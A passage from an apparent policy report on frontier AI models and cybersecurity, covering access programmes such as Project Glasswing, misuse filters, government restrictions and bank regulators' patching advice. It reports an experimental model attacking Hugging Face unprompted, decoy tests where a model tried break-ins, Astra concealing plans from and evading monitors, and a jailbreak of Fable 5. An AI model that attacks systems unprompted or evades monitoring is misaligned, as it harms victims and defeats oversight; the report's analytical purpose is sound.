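| What chance would produce | 30 | 26 |
| Complete | 50 | 10 |

The number of flaws open to attack varies by a factor of four, even though neither side has become better at searching. If defenders find every flaw that attackers find, the only flaws left open are those whose fixes owners didn't install in time.

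The best-known estimate from before AI suggests that different people rarely find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. It estimated that after a year, others would have found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection. If so, a flaw that a defender finds is rarely one that an attacker already has.

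Critics of that conclusion point to higher estimates. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris studied thousands of reported flaws in browsers, Android and other software and concluded that someone else finds 15% to 20% of them within a year. Neither sample is typical. RAND's exploits came from one source, which may have favoured flaws that were hard to find, and the study couldn't count people who found the same flaws and kept quiet. The flaws in *Taking Stock* came from heavily examined programs, where many people look in the same places.

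AI has probably raised the rate of rediscovery since then. Copies of Mythos Preview could find the same flaw hundreds of times unless they were told to look at different files. Calif and OpenAI reported the same problem in PHP on the same day. In March 2026, Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) said that duplicate reports for Firefox had increased and that outsiders had found flaws before Mozilla's own tools did. Mozilla responded by reserving seven days for its automated tools to find a new flaw first.

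All of this evidence comes from people who report what they find. Attackers have a reason to search differently, since a flaw that everybody finds will soon be patched. An attacker could use a different model or focus on programs nobody else is scanning. Overlap may therefore be high for Firefox and low for the many small programs a company also depends on.

### How fast do fixes reach the machine?

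Some systems get patched much faster than others. Firefox users generally get a fix within days of its release, and large web hosts protected their PHP customers on the first day. But Cisco Talos expected that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems would never get the patch. That is close to the 50% column in the model, where better tools never start to favour defenders.

Anthropic advises software makers to release fixes sooner and make updates easier to install, and asks companies to spend less time testing those updates. It also recommends precautions that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, a second step at login and detailed records of activity. Most of this advice is old, but it is more valuable now because following it limits what an attacker can do with a flaw that nobody else knows about.

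### How much new code does AI add?

Flaws will run out only if defenders remove them faster than programmers add them. ISRG warns that any change, including a security fix, can introduce a flaw, so even if a project reached zero flaws, it would struggle to stay there. AI also lets programmers write much more code.

If AI tripled the amount of new code and each thousand lines contained as many flaws as before, checks before release would have to catch two thirds of the flaws to keep the number reaching users from rising. That may be achievable. In May, Mozilla planned to have its system examine each change to Firefox as it came in, and expected this to work at least as well as searching whole files. But a small company that publishes whatever its AI model writes may not check at all.

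Mozilla's claim that defenders can find every flaw depends partly on people having designed Firefox in separate parts that a person can understand. Mozilla sees a further risk if AI writes programs too complicated for people to understand, because flaws could then become harder to find as fast as the models get better at finding them. Maintainers would also find it harder to review a repair or tell whether a program is doing what it should.

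## Who should be allowed to use the strongest models?

If powerful models help attackers first and defenders later, defenders should get them before attackers do. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 to give defenders what it calls "a head start". Since then, OpenAI has also limited who can use its models for security work, and the US government has twice intervened over who could use a new model.

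### How long is a head start?

A head start is useful only if it lasts long enough for defenders to write and install patches. It also has to go to defenders whose repairs protect many other people, and they have to keep attackers from getting hold of their access. For any one defender:

head start = date attackers can use a comparable model − date the defender gets access

In June, Anthropic still expected many other companies to have comparable models in six to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a freely downloadable model that roughly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits. The table counts each group's head start from that release.

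| Defenders | Access to a Mythos model | Head start over GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | by 7 April | four to five months |
| Second Glasswing group | from 2 June | two to three months |
| Claude Security customers, scans only | 21 August | roughly none |
| Other vetted security professionals | from 6 October | one to two months late |

The last group could also have downloaded GLM-5.3, so they were level with attackers. But only the organisations Anthropic chose in the spring had a real lead. Four months was plenty for Mozilla, which can assign paid engineers to repairs, but far too short for many volunteer maintainers. In November, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch.

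### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 other founding partners. They were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip and network equipment makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Most of the founders make products that many other organisations use, so one repair by Microsoft or Apple can protect people outside the project.

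Partners could use Mythos Preview to search their own software and open-source programs. Anthropic covered much of the cost at first, and would later charge $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It asked partners to share what they learned as far as they could, and promised to report publicly within 90 days. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

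On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries access to its Mythos model, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't check whether it chose well. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among them.

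Adding members protects more software but creates more places where access could leak. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its account. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With 200, it is about 87%. Anthropic required the new members to meet its security standards first, which should lower the risk for each one. A stolen login is less serious than a stolen model, because Anthropic can cancel the login once it notices. As the PHP emergency showed, trusted insiders can also give secrets away by mistake.

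### From invitations to application forms

In October Anthropic opened its Mythos models to security professionals who apply and pass a check. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access, and existing Glasswing members move to the highest.

| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
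| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently slower |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The US government takes part in reviewing every application for the highest level. For Red Team Access, a security firm can show a recent CVE credit or a recognised accreditation. A small firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. An independent researcher can't apply for that level, however skilled. Anthropic also normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse.

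Other customers can get some of the benefit without using the model directly. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security, its code-scanning product, would run on Mythos 5. A customer submits code and gets back a list of flaws with suggested patches, but can't ask the model for an exploit. This removes the most dangerous step but not all the risk, because a list of unpatched flaws also helps attackers, and anyone can copy open-source code and submit it.

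OpenAI began vetting security users earlier. In February it announced a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, along with $10 million in credits, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. By May it had three access levels: a public model with the usual restrictions, looser filters for defensive work, and a separate model called GPT-5.5-Cyber at the top (Machine Herald, 2026).

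OpenAI's Patch the Planet, the programme behind Calif's audit of PHP, can also bring in outside experts to search for flaws. That suits projects run by volunteers, who may be allowed to use a powerful model but lack the time to learn how.

### What filters block, and for whom

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger protections, went to the public. Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and added classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the conversation and block anything that looks like harmful security work. Blocked requests go to an older, weaker model.

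A request to find the flaws in a program looks the same to a classifier whether it comes from the program's maintainer or from someone who wants to attack its users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin" that it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Even an accurate filter can block many honest users, because they far outnumber attackers. Suppose a model gets 100,000 security requests, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest will block 99 malicious requests and 4,995 legitimate ones, or about 50 legitimate requests for every malicious one. These numbers are invented, but any filter for rare misuse has this problem. Hugging Face ran into it while investigating the attack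 on its own systems.

OpenAI gave a similar warning before releasing its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but if a company runs the model through its own software, the task stops without that option.

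Users can also get past filters with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats a model's safeguards. Most jailbreaks unlock a single behaviour. A universal jailbreak would unlock a range of attacks, and nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant, so it tries to make jailbreaks difficult to develop and to notice them quickly. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do and how easy it is to find.

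### Astra reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, has a level called "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real and critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

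On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this level, the first of its models to do so.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but its training data might have included information about those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public more recently. Astra took control far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built a web page that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account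 full control.

The test results are impressive, although OpenAI's definition of the rating requires "many" critical systems and its public account describes only a few. The company ran the tests with the access it gives to vetted defenders, so ordinary users shouldn't get the same results. OpenAI had some reason to avoid the rating, because it delayed the company's product.

The framework allows a Critical model to go on sale if its safeguards are good enough. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter rules, isolated its test systems, strengthened the encryption of the model's parameters and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. It also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed security requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The remaining 8.5% would have to get past the classifiers.

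The safeguards also have to cover a model that attacks someone unprompted, as OpenAI's experimental model did to Hugging Face. When OpenAI recreated the conditions of that incident with decoy targets, Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. Monitoring is therefore less likely to catch an attack if Astra's training fails to prevent one.

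OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, with more vetted defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI both set the threshold and decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

### An executive order with a voluntary framework

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking skills, and has the head of the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

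Under the order, developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. Several news reports describe this as 30 days before public release, but partners could get the model earlier than the public. Trump also ordered agencies to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including these models where appropriate. The agencies must also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches.

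The order rules out using this framework to create a mandatory licence for new models, but PPC Land notes that the framework resembles a mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days later the government used a different power. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter banning any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't immediately check the nationalities of hundreds of millions of users, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

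The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's filters. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the researchers essentially asked the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic objected that the result was minor and that its filters were already the strongest on any public model. It argued that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak would stop every developer from releasing anything.

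Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several weaker ones, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. If these results are right, the withdrawal kept almost nothing from attackers. But the public has mostly heard Anthropic's side, because the letter gave no details of the government's concern. David Sacks, a White House adviser quoted by InfoQ (2026), called the matter a "safety issue" and hoped Anthropic would fix it so that Fable could return as soon as possible.

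Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, more staff and computing power for joint tests, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks.

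Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two to three weeks. They presumably still had Mythos Preview, because the ban didn't cover Anthropic's other models. Foreign partners waited longest because the first approval covered only US organisations.

### GPT-5.6, and a framework nobody can read

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the model went to about 20 government-approved organisations on 26 June. The White House then cleared a general launch for 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

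Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its limit voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. But in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, the company objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, and said it should not become "the long-term default".

OpenAI could not easily refuse a government request two weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw its best models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is therefore voluntary in name only. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. The argument doesn't require proof that officials threatened OpenAI, because Anthropic's example was enough pressure. However, the GPT-5.6 delay lasted only 13 days, and the government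 did allow the model's release.

The bigger problem is that nobody outside the process can check the rules. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approvals "opaque" and "almost vibes-based".

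Anthropic imposed the next restriction itself. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Five months earlier Anthropic had called Fable 5's filters the strongest it had ever used, so the pause suggests that its models are improving faster than its filters.

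### Should private companies choose who gets protected?

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A security company with a Mythos model could build products its rivals can't match, so Anthropic's choice of partners affects who wins business. Anthropic and OpenAI also earn money from the access they ration.

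Somebody still has to decide who can use a model that is too dangerous to release to everyone but too useful to withhold entirely. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually take over this work. Its October rules improve on private lobbying because applicants can read what evidence they need, but the company can still withdraw access at its "sole discretion".

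Letting the government choose who gets access has its own dangers. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical case in which officials, acting under secret rules, name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. Both the Center and Anthropic want Congress to write the rules into law and limit what officials can do. That seems the best answer to this objection. Whoever decides, whether a government or a company, should follow published criteria and give rejected applicants some way to appeal.

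### The defenders who have to wait

On 1 June, PPC Land reports, the European Commission confirmed an agreement to use Mythos, eight weeks after Microsoft and Google got access. The export ban then showed that the US government could cut off foreign defenders in an evening. A government or company outside the United States can't safely plan its defence around a tool it could lose that quickly.

Small firms also have to wait, and financial regulators have the same worry about small banks. The usual reply is that small firms benefit indirectly, which is true of the software they buy. A local clinic, for example, gets the repairs that Microsoft makes with Mythos. But those repairs don't cover a program written for the clinic's own use, or an obscure one like MONAI Label, whose makers weren't among the chosen partners. Code scans and Anthropic's new $35 million fund for open-source security reach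 more of these programs, but they arrived in August, around the same time as GLM-5.3.

Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had reached 200 partners, a fraction of 1% of that number.

### Are the warnings marketing?

When a company says its model is too dangerous to sell, it also advertises how good the model is. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing", according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Machine Herald. Days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted users only, and by September it was describing its own model as a critical risk.

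A warning can attract customers and still be accurate. Outside tests have largely confirmed the claims about Mythos Preview's exploits, though not the claims about how much better it finds flaws. Restricting a model also costs its developer sales, at least in the short run, which makes the warning more credible. The developers' statements are still poor evidence on how long to keep a model restricted, because developers can profit from either an early release or a long period of exclusive access.

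### Do open-weight models make restriction pointless?

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't cancel an account, update a filter or recall the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if they are applied at the right points in the supply chain. American law may not help much more. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, and a US law would not bind a developer in China.

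Open-weight models defeat any plan to keep a given level of ability from attackers permanently. If Kimi K2.7 could already do what worried the government, open models had made the June withdrawal of Fable 5 largely pointless even before GLM-5.3 came out. A head start is meant only to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers gain the same ability, and the first Glasswing partners had fixed many serious ones by the time theirs ended.

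Developers can also repeat the process with each new model. When GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners already had Mythos 5, and Astra followed within weeks. Each round is worthwhile only if defenders use it to install fixes. If the gap stays at about four months, the open-source projects that needed longer than that the first time will need more reviewers and maintainers, and earlier access to a model.

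## What do financial regulators now ask of banks?

In May 2026, the month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, British and euro-area authorities told banks to fix software flaws faster. They have repeated this several times since, mostly as advice. Banks buy much of their software, so even a bank with access to the strongest AI models often has to wait for a supplier's patch. The binding rules, which are older, require banks to keep essential services running, and a hurried patch can stop those services just as an attack can.

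### Why finance reacted early

The financial sector already saw hacking as one of its main dangers. In a survey from the first half of 2026, before the latest AI models came out, 82% of respondents put a cyber-attack among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system, according to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Attacks on other industries had added to the worry. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said in a speech that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reported more than 200 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024.

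Banks' systems are also hard to repair. Many banks keep customers' accounts on systems written decades ago and extended ever since, so a small change in one place can break something in another. The Bank of England says that old technology, complex approval procedures and many outside components can delay a repair even when a bank knows about the flaw.

A bank also can't easily switch everything off for an afternoon, as many website owners did in the PHP emergency. If it stops payments, wages arrive late, shops can't pay their suppliers, and other banks don't receive money they were counting on.

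After a cyber attack, customers can lose confidence even in banks whose systems still work. A bank lends out most of its customers' deposits, so it couldn't repay everyone at once. If customers of a hacked bank can't see their balances for a day, some will try to move their money as soon as they can. Customers of an unharmed bank may do the same, because they can't tell which banks are safe. The Bank of England thinks a severe incident could weaken confidence in the whole financial system, especially if nobody could judge its scale at the time.

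### How one flaw could reach many banks

Suppose 30 banks exchange payment files using the same program, made by a small company. An attacker finds a flaw in the program and uses it to break into two of the banks. The supplier doesn't know how many others the attacker has reached, so it advises all 30 to disconnect the program. The 28 banks that weren't attacked then can't exchange payment files either.

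The supplier releases a patch the next day, and all 30 banks want the supplier's help at once. Before reconnecting, each bank has to compare its records with the other banks' records, because a payment may have left one bank without reaching the next. A bank that installs the patch in an hour may still have to wait for slower ones. Meanwhile, its customers have heard that "the banks" have been hacked.

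This example is invented, but the Bank of England describes trouble spreading in the same ways: a break-in at a shared supplier, a precautionary shutdown, and many firms struggling to patch and restore connected systems at the same time. It is particularly concerned about smaller shared suppliers and about telecoms and energy companies, which finance depends on but financial regulators don't supervise.

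In June 2023 criminals used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from many organisations. Because of the attack, UK financial firms reported 49 cyber incidents that month, the highest monthly total in five years (Seers, 2026, *UK finance sector cyber incidents hit second-highest level in five years*). The attackers did not stop payments, so the case shows how many organisations a flaw in one supplier's software can affect, but not how a payment system would cope with an attack.

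In July the Financial Policy Committee set out three scenarios. In the best one, defenders keep up with attackers, and the main burden is constant patching. In the middle one, large banks cope but disruption spreads through suppliers they share. The worst one requires AI to keep getting better at attacks, attackers to get hold of it quickly, and firms to adapt too slowly.

The first two conditions for the worst case now look close to being met. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, came out the month after the report, and OpenAI's Astra followed in September. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) mentions the progress of open-weight models and describes cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat than before. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the third condition, how quickly banks and their suppliers adapt, which is also the one regulators can influence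 most.

### From the May statement to the November practices

UK financial firms and authorities prepare for disruption together through a standing group, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. In May the group met with the National Cyber Security Centre to discuss the new models. On 15 May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, published a joint statement.

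In the statement, the FCA and its partners judged that the strongest models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could do, at greater speed and lower cost. They asked boards to understand the risk and pay for defences, and asked firms to fix flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale". But they added in a note that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) agreed that the statement contains no new requirements but called it a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply the old ones. Ignoring the advice does not in itself break a rule, but a bank that does so and later suffers a long outage will find it hard to tell its supervisor that the problem was unforeseeable.

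The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, followed within two weeks, telling banks to speed up their repairs (Pape, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*, 29 May 2026). In July the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, discussed policy options in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026).

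Global bodies were working on the subject too. The Bank of England's July report cites the International Monetary Fund's May analysis of AI-enabled cyber risk. It also mentions a June consultation on responsible AI adoption, partly about cyber risk, by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks that could spread across borders. On 31 August the board published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of major economies. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bailey asked financial firms and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

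On 9 September the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper on how supervisors could respond. Yong calls the strongest models a "game changer" because they reduce the expertise, time and money that a sophisticated attack requires. Yong also sees significant opportunities for defenders, such as finding flaws and responding to incidents faster. The paper is analysis for supervisors and is not legally binding on banks.

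A week earlier, the FCA had published firms' accounts of using the models. Firms reported improvements in finding and analysing flaws, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), but the FCA stressed the controls and processes that make a model's results useful and safe. By early October the FCA sounded more urgent. Hodge (2026), in *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*, reported its concern that firms' existing controls couldn't keep up.

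On 19 November the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, published two documents. One describes effective practices for managing cyber risks from AI. It is non-binding, and the regulators are not consulting on it (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have*, 2026). The other is draft guidance on cyber resilience in general, open for comment until 26 February 2027. Shepherd (2026), in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, describes it as clarifying how existing rules apply to cybersecurity, without adding new ones.

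| Date in 2026 | Publication | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | UK joint statement | None of its own; relies on existing rules |
| Late May | ECB's call for faster fixes | A supervisor's message; the binding duties are in EU law |
| 31 August | Financial Stability Board's letter | None |
| 2 September | FCA's observations from firms | None |
| 9 September | Bank for International Settlements paper | None |
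| 19 November | UK practices on AI and cyber risk | None |
| 19 November | UK guidance on cyber resilience | Draft; explains binding rules |

### What a bank has to do

When a flaw like PHP2Shell is announced, a bank first has to find out where it runs PHP. Its own website is the obvious place, but PHP may also be inside a firewall or a program that a supplier runs for the bank. A bank without an up-to-date list of its systems and their components could spend the first day searching. The May statement therefore asks firms to be able to identify and monitor the outside applications, code libraries and services in their networks.

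The bank must then decide which systems to repair first. The November practices recommend "exposure management", which means continuously looking for weaknesses an attacker could use, including wrong settings as well as flaws in code. Firms should start with systems that outsiders can reach and work inwards. A moderately serious flaw on the public website may therefore come before a critical one on a machine that only three employees can use.

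Because attackers with advanced AI may need only hours or days to exploit a flaw, the regulators encourage automatic patching where feasible, particularly "hot patching", which updates a program without interrupting the service. Many older systems can't be updated this way, so banks have to plan short periods of downtime and warn customers, which is inconvenient but much better than an unplanned outage on payday.

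Some systems will have no patch, and the joint statement asks boards to take account of the extra risk from products that their makers no longer support. Until a bank replaces such a product, the bank can isolate it so that an attacker who gets in may reach only one machine.

The bank also has to practise recovering from an attack that succeeds. UK regulators described how well-prepared firms do this in the Bank of England's *Effective practices* (2025), six months before Mythos Preview. The Financial Policy Committee is now asking whether some systems need stronger recovery options. One is a "bare metal rebuild", in which engineers reinstall a system from scratch in an isolated environment so that no hidden program from the attacker survives. Another is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service while the main system is down. A rehearsal would show, for example, whether a rebuild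 planned to take 12 hours actually takes three days.

Finally, the bank has to ask its suppliers how quickly they fix serious flaws, whom they would help first in an emergency, and which suppliers they themselves depend on. Large banks can set terms on these points in a contract, but a small bank may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

The Bank of England recognises that small firms have fewer specialists to install and check security fixes, although their systems are often simpler because they buy most of their software. It sees a case for shared tools that would spare each firm the cost of building its own defences.

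Banks can use AI for much of this work, but the November practices warn that a model can give different results when it assesses the same system twice, so people have to check its findings. Human oversight must be "capable of changing outcomes", so an employee can't simply approve everything the model suggests. The Bank of England adds that if many firms depend on a handful of AI companies for their repairs, those companies become additional shared suppliers that could fail. Banks had a preview of that risk in June, when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in one evening.

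### The update that did the damage

On 19 July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update with information about new attack methods to Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. The update made Windows computers crash, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and staff and customers of some banks couldn't use the banks' systems.

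CrowdStrike later traced the crash to a memory error. The new update made the program look for a 21st value in a list of 20, so it read memory beyond the end of the list. An automated check should have caught the problem but had a bug. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't help computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand over the following days.

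Defensive software caused the outage, with no attacker involved. The outage spread so widely because so many organisations had bought the software from the same supplier. Such failures are why banks have rules for changing important systems. Typically, an engineer proposes a change, a second person approves it, a team tests it on a copy of the system, and the bank installs it at a quiet time with a way to undo it.

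Banks may no longer have enough time to follow those rules. In his letter, Bailey asks firms to prepare for more flaws and faster patching, and warns of new "operational and resilience challenges" if testing and recovery can't adapt, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. The Financial Policy Committee expects more errors and a greater risk of disruption in all three of its scenarios, because each requires much more patching. In May, for example, the security company Palo Alto Networks announced 26 numbered vulnerabilities in its products in one update, when it usually has fewer than five a month.

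A small calculation shows why the right speed depends on the system. The numbers are invented. Suppose a patch has a 5% chance of causing an outage if a bank installs it untested, 1% after a day of tests and 0.5% after ten days. A break-in costs ten times as much as an outage. Then:

expected cost = chance of an outage + 10 × chance of a break-in while waiting

| Situation | Install at once | After 1 day | After 10 days |
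|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can't use the flaw yet | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Internal system, 0.01% chance of a break-in per day | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Internet-facing system, 1% chance per day | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.96 |

Costs are in units of one outage. In the first row, ten days of testing is the best choice. That row roughly matches the conditions banks designed their procedures for, when attackers needed a month to turn a patch into an exploit and waiting cost almost nothing. In the last row, ten days of testing costs about 19 times as much as installing the patch untested. For the internal system, a day of testing is still worthwhile. A single deadline for every patch would therefore be a mistake, and the regulators' advice to start with systems that outsiders can reach makes sense.

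CrowdStrike's failure also suggests a way to reduce the conflict. The company sent the update to all its customers at once, and they couldn't delay that type of update. If it had gone to a few thousand computers first, the crashes would have been obvious within minutes. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control. A bank can also install an urgent patch in stages, starting with a few machines and watching them for an hour before continuing with the rest. This won't reveal a fault that appears only when the bank calculates interest at the end of the month, so the bank still needs a quick way to go back to the old version.

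### Rules in the EU, the UK and the US

The EU has the most detailed law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied directly to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must keep an inventory of their systems and a register of contracts with technology suppliers, test their defences and report major incidents. Rules made under DORA also require them to scan the systems that support their critical functions for flaws at least once a week.

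DORA normally requires firms to test and approve a change before they make it, but it lets them use an emergency procedure for an urgent patch and complete the full review afterwards. A European bank can therefore patch its website in an afternoon without breaking the rules, provided it has prepared the procedure in advance and records what it did.

UK regulators require each firm to identify its important business services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, the most disruption the service can suffer without causing intolerable harm. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible situations. For example, a bank that sets a one-day limit for payment disruption has to show that it could restore payments within a day even after a serious attack.

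This allows planned downtime. A two-hour closure on a Sunday night is well within a one-day limit, and may prevent an attack that would exceed it. But time alone can be a poor measure of harm, since two hours on payday may stop far more payments than ten hours on a Sunday. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the most advanced firms also consider the number and value of the transactions they couldn't complete.

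AI may also change which situations count as plausible. The Bank of England thinks faster attacks on several firms at once have become more credible. If supervisors adopt that view when they assess banks, the rule becomes stricter without any change to its wording. A bank that could restore payments in a day after an attack on its own systems might need much longer if its main supplier were also helping 30 other banks.

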